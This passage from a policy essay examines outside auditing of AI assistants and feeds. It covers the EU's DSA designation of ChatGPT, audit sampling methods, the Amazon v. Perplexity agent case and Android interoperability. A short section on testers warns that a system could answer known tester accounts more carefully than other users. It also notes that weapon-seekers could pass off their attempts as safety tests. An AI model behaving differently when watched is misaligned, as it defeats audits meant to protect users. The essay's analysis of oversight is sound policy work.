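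Bans on automated collection are also more likely to deter researchers than criminals, because a university ethics board may reject a project that breaks a platform's terms of service, while someone stealing chat logs will ignore them. Lawsuits can usefully stop companies that operate openly, such as BrandTotal. But none of the harvesting extensions described above was a research project, and most collected data from many sites at once, so the browser stores were better placed to stop them than any single platform.

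A company's motives for objecting to a tool are hard to prove and may be mixed, but it is easier to judge whether the objection would disappear if the tool were safe. Facebook's objection to Barclay's extension would have remained, because the company complained that the extension automated actions on the site, which it would have done however little data it collected. The complaint about the NYU extension was at least partly about data, and an independent review could have settled much of it. The record of abuse justifies requiring such a review before a tool handles other people's posts, but it doesn't justify letting the company that the tool is meant to examine decide whether to allow it.

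## Whether the model carries over to AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now make some of the choices that ranking systems make. When someone asks which product to buy or what a politician has done, the assistant selects which sources to use and what to mention. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the law it had used to fine X. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the law's threshold.

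### A list and an answer

An outsider can rearrange a feed because it is a list, but an assistant usually writes a single answer. This affects each of the four powers of oversight differently.

| Power | On a feed | On an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Record posts, mostly by other people | Record a conversation, including everything the user typed |
| Test | Compare the feeds of accounts that differ in one respect | Ask the same question many times, changing one detail |
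| Change | Reorder, hide or add posts | Alter the request, edit the answer or use another model |
| Compel | EU law covers the whole feed | EU law clearly covers ChatGPT's search, but its coverage of ordinary chat is disputed |

Suppose a woman asks an assistant which air purifier to buy for a small bedroom. The assistant combines her question with the company's standing system instructions, which users normally cannot see, and with notes from earlier conversations, including one that she has a cat. The AI model searches the web, receives 20 pages, relies on three of them and recommends the Model A purifier. An advertisement appears below the answer.

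An outside tool could try to improve the answer in three ways.

| Method | What the tool does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the request | Adds "compare four models and cite independent tests" | The assistant may not comply, and it still uses its own search results |
| Edit the answer | Notes that a cited reviewer earns commission on Model A | The tool cannot see the 17 pages the assistant rejected |
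| Substitute another model | Sends the question elsewhere and shows that answer instead | The other model does not know about the cat |

Altering the request is much less precise than reordering a feed. Piccardi and colleagues' extension could move a post down exactly 150 places, while an added instruction only makes some answers more likely than others. The company's own instructions may also take priority over anything the tool adds.

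Editing an assistant's answer is awkward because its sentences depend on one another. An extension can hide one hostile post and leave the rest of the feed intact, but deleting an assistant's recommendation of a product might leave two paragraphs of reasons to buy it. Assistants also tend to display answers a few words at a time, so the tool has to delay the answer until it is complete or let the user read the original first. Adding a note is safer than rewriting because the user can still see what the assistant wrote.

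Substitution gives the outsider the most control, as full replacement does on a feed, but it does not show why the first assistant chose Model A. None of the three methods would expose the system instructions, the rejected pages or the influence of the note about the cat. A commercial deal that affected the recommendation would also be hidden from the woman, even though she can see the advertisement below the answer.

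### Testing what an assistant recommends

Assistants are easier to test than feeds in one respect, since an auditor can write a question and ask it repeatedly without recruiting anyone or waiting for the right posts to appear. The auditor needs to repeat the question because language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different recommendations.

Suppose the assistant recommends Model A in 50% of its answers to the plain question and in 60% when the user mentions a cat. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need about 390 answers to each version, or 780 in all. The auditor could collect them cheaply by computer, without the recruitment costs of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But the result would apply only to one wording of one question, and the assistant might answer differently for people who have long histories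 with it.

Many researchers would find it simplest to send such questions through a developer API, which gives programs direct access to a model. The consumer product may use the same model, but it adds its own system instructions and may add stored memories, web search and advertisements. It may also pass easy questions to a cheaper model. With the API, the developer chooses many of these settings, and a model tested without web search might recommend a purifier that is no longer sold. The auditor would learn something about the model, but little about what the woman would have seen.

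An auditor can get closer to what users see by opening ordinary accounts and asking questions in the product itself. Automating the questions may breach the company's terms, however, and new accounts have no history. Donated conversations, like those the National Internet Observatory holds, partly make up for this because they show what real people ask and what answers they get. But conversations reveal far more about a person than feeds do, as the extensions that harvested chats showed, so donors may remove the ones in which an assistant's advice matters most.

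Some questions require the company's own records. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access under the Digital Services Act to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in its search results, reduce visits to news sites. Test searches could show how often a summary appears and which publishers it cites, but not how many readers then click through.

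Researchers could adapt the field experiments on X and Facebook to study how an assistant's answers affect people. They could randomly assign volunteers to see either the original answers or the same answers with notes about their sources, then compare what the volunteers believe or buy. Rewriting the answers would be riskier than reordering posts, because an error the researchers introduced into an answer about medication could injure someone.

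### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. OpenAI has also announced that it will sell ads in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will have to keep a public archive of them. Researchers could check that archive against what volunteers saw, as the French study of X did.

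It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that they cover its information retrieval but not its conversation. Stan adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the Commission's decision more broadly, because it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They point out that a company must assess risks from its service and any "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they leave the question open, noting that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

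If the assistant searched the web for air purifiers for the woman with the cat, its choice of sources would fall within the designation. If it answered from what the model had learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the designation didn't cover the answer, even though the two answers might look almost the same to her.

Vetted researchers could ask for data that no extension can collect, such as the pages ChatGPT retrieved and did not cite. OpenAI could object that the request endangers its trade secrets, or that the company does not keep such records. Other qualified researchers will have a right to data that are publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but each answer appears to only one user and so may not count as public. The Commission's reasoning in the X case again supports collecting data through test accounts, since anyone can open an account and ask a question. It gives less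 support for collecting volunteers' conversations, which are not public.

### Assistants that read feeds

An AI assistant can serve as middleware. A browser agent, meaning an assistant that can click, scroll and type on websites, could go through a user's X feed and return ten posts that are not about politics. The user would describe the ranking in ordinary language, and nobody would need to write an extension for the site. The agent would still see only the posts X selected. X might also treat the agent's scrolling and pausing as the user's behavior and adjust its later predictions to match.

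Whether a company may offer such an agent against a website's wishes is the subject of a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity released a browser called Comet in 2025, with an optional agent that can shop for its user. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how the agent works:

1. The user asks the agent to find an item on Amazon.
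2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
3. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on what to do next, and the agent carries them out in the user's browser.

Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. The companies disagreed mainly over the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had called the question close, issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The appeals court suspended the injunction and then overturned it on August 4.

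The appeals court decided that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorization, and the court treated the agent as a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping an agent enter the store. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because only one security risk cited by its expert involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

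The decision fits between two earlier cases about Facebook.

| Tool | How it reached the platform | Result under the hacking law |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Its own computers connected to Facebook | Violation after Facebook told it to stop |
| BrandTotal's UpVoice, 2021 version | Logged what Facebook sent to the user's browser | Meta lost |
| Perplexity's agent | Acted in the user's browser, following instructions from Perplexity's servers | Amazon unlikely to win |

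The Ninth Circuit did not think either earlier case matched. In the first, it had assumed, without examining the point, that Power gained access. The second involved a passive extension, while Perplexity's agent navigates the site.

The ruling helps tools like Unfollow Everything 2.0, which would have sent its requests through the user's browser and needed no instructions from an outside server. If the maker of such a tool does not itself gain access to Facebook, a letter withdrawing permission should matter much less under the hacking law. The finding against BrandTotal's older programs, which also worked through users' browsers, now looks harder to defend. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had represented Zuckerman, says in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* that it and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's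 interpretation.

But the court limited its decision to the facts presented so far, and left open whether Perplexity might control the agent enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. It also said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Developers are therefore in roughly the same position as BrandTotal was with its later extension, safer from the hacking law but still exposed to breach-of-contract claims.

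On September 10, the appeals court turned down Amazon's latest request to stop Perplexity's agent (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). New evidence about how the agent works could matter a good deal because the judges tied their ruling closely to the record.

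The evening before it filed the complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This wording makes the customer's own agreement central to the dispute, and a customer is far easier to deter than Meta. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Constantin also reports that Amazon objects to agents bypassing the personalization in its store, as any tool that replaced the company's ranking would.

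Meta shut down Louis Barclay's extension for automating actions on Facebook, but it is now on the other side of that argument. Its position also shows a weakness of using agents as middleware. Someone who asked Meta's Muse to summarize an X feed would replace one social media company's choices with another's, and Muse's instructions would be as hidden as X's weights.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable in principle, because a shop has an interest in knowing whether a person or a program is placing an order. But an identified agent is easy to block, and Amazon may have a competitive reason to block agents because it sells its own. A rule that required agents to identify themselves could also forbid companies from rejecting them for competitive reasons, but someone would have to decide whether a rejection was competitive.

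### Android and rival assistants

The EU has addressed a similar conflict on phones. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must open Android to competing AI services under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act. The decision, described in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, covers 11 features. With the user's consent, outside assistants will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, read the screen, and use apps on the user's behalf.

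Two of these features could help outsiders reach feeds in phone apps, which browser extensions cannot alter. Access to the screen would let an assistant read posts as the user scrolls. Screen automation would let it open an app in a separate virtual window and imitate the user's taps. For example, an assistant could go through a user's Instagram feed in the background and then show the posts in a different order. It would have to show them in its own window, because no feature on the published list lets it rearrange posts inside Instagram.

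The decision binds Google but not Meta, so Instagram could still object to the automation under its own terms, as Amazon did with Muse. Google must make most features available by August 1, 2027, and has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

For five sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may admit only services that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent third parties will certify the services, and each application must receive an answer within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for giving Google back discretion that the Commission's April draft had ruled out. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the draft well targeted, but it appeared before the Commission settled the final terms.

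Some certification is sensible for software that can read every app on a phone. Google's role is most troubling when the applicant is a rival assistant, because rejecting it protects Gemini. Google would have less reason to exclude a research tool that recorded Instagram, although such a tool might have to use the separate process for non-AI services. The independent certifiers could reduce the conflict of interest if Google could not overrule them. The draft terms Google must publish by February 2027 should show how much authority the certifiers will have.

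A second decision on the same day lets chatbots with search functions buy anonymized Google Search data from January 2027 under a set price formula, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This should help competing assistants find better sources and so make them more attractive substitutes. However, the data go to search providers, and the decision does not give auditors a way to examine Google's own answers.

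### Could an assistant become a gatekeeper?

These duties apply to Google because the Commission has designated Android and Google Search. ChatGPT is harder to classify because generative AI is not one of the categories in the Digital Markets Act. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that the Commission cannot designate a company for a standalone AI service unless the service fits an existing category, such as search engine, web browser or virtual assistant. *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* (Goehsl, 2026) examines the problem using the example of AI shopping assistants, which can search, advise and buy in a single conversation.

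The Commission has chosen to work within the existing categories for now. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the Commission will assess whether certain AI services should count as virtual assistants. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that, by June 2026, large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants. According to Eunews, a Commission spokesperson told reporters in July that designating ChatGPT was possible. Vermeulen and Lemoine see another route to designation through the search engine category, now that the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act.

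The choice of category would affect what outsiders gain. Article 6(7) covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems, so if ChatGPT were designated a virtual assistant, OpenAI could have to give other developers the same access to the features ChatGPT controls as OpenAI's own services have. The portability duty would apply under either category. If the woman could continuously move her stored notes to a rival, she could switch without explaining the cat again. Neither duty would entitle anyone to see the system instructions or the reasons for a recommendation.

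### Protecting people who test assistants

Auditors of AI assistants need some protection that researchers who record feeds may not need. To find out whether an assistant gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, a tester may have to pose as a teenager and ask for it. This can break the product's rules, and the company could then close the account and end the study.

Senator Coons's draft safe harbor would probably not protect people who test AI assistants, because it covers ads and publicly available posts on platforms, not answers written for one tester. Extending it to those answers would raise fewer privacy problems than recording feeds does, since the tester writes the questions and the conversation doesn't include the tester's friends. The greater danger is that other people would claim the same protection. A competitor could copy millions of answers to train its own model, and someone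 seeking instructions for a weapon could call the attempt a safety test. Lawmakers could limit protection to the collection a study needs, forbid commercial reuse, and require testers to report dangerous flaws to the company before publishing them.

A safe harbor that only banned lawsuits would not adequately protect AI evaluators. Facebook never sued the NYU researchers, but it stopped much of their work by closing their accounts. A useful safe harbor would also have to restrict account closures, or at least let an independent body reverse them.

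Registration creates a further problem because a company that knows which accounts belong to testers can give them more careful answers than other users receive. Testers could instead register their plans in confidence with a regulator or university and identify their accounts to the company only after they had finished. The company could still investigate real misuse but could not prepare for the test.

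### Rival assistants or outside oversight

People who distrust one assistant can already ask another. Unlike a social network, an assistant is useful whether or not the user's friends have it. Competition between assistants might therefore provide the choice that the Stanford group wanted from competing ranking services, without anyone having to edit another company's answers. That competition would be stronger if users could move their saved memories from one assistant to another and if all assistants had equal access to phones.

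This is a good argument against building a large market in tools that rewrite answers. Each tool adds another company that reads the conversation and another set of hidden instructions, and users could often get the same benefit by switching assistants. The case for tools that annotate answers is stronger, especially for narrow tasks such as flagging paid reviews.

Competition is a weaker substitute for outside testing. The woman cannot tell from one answer, or even from three assistants' answers, whether the products favor advertisers or treat people with cats differently. If a few assistants answer most political questions, their makers will have the kind of influence over public debate that worried the Stanford group, and users will not learn how the makers use it by switching assistants. An auditor who puts the same thousand questions to each assistant could find a pattern that no single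 user would notice, and publishing it would help people who never install anything.
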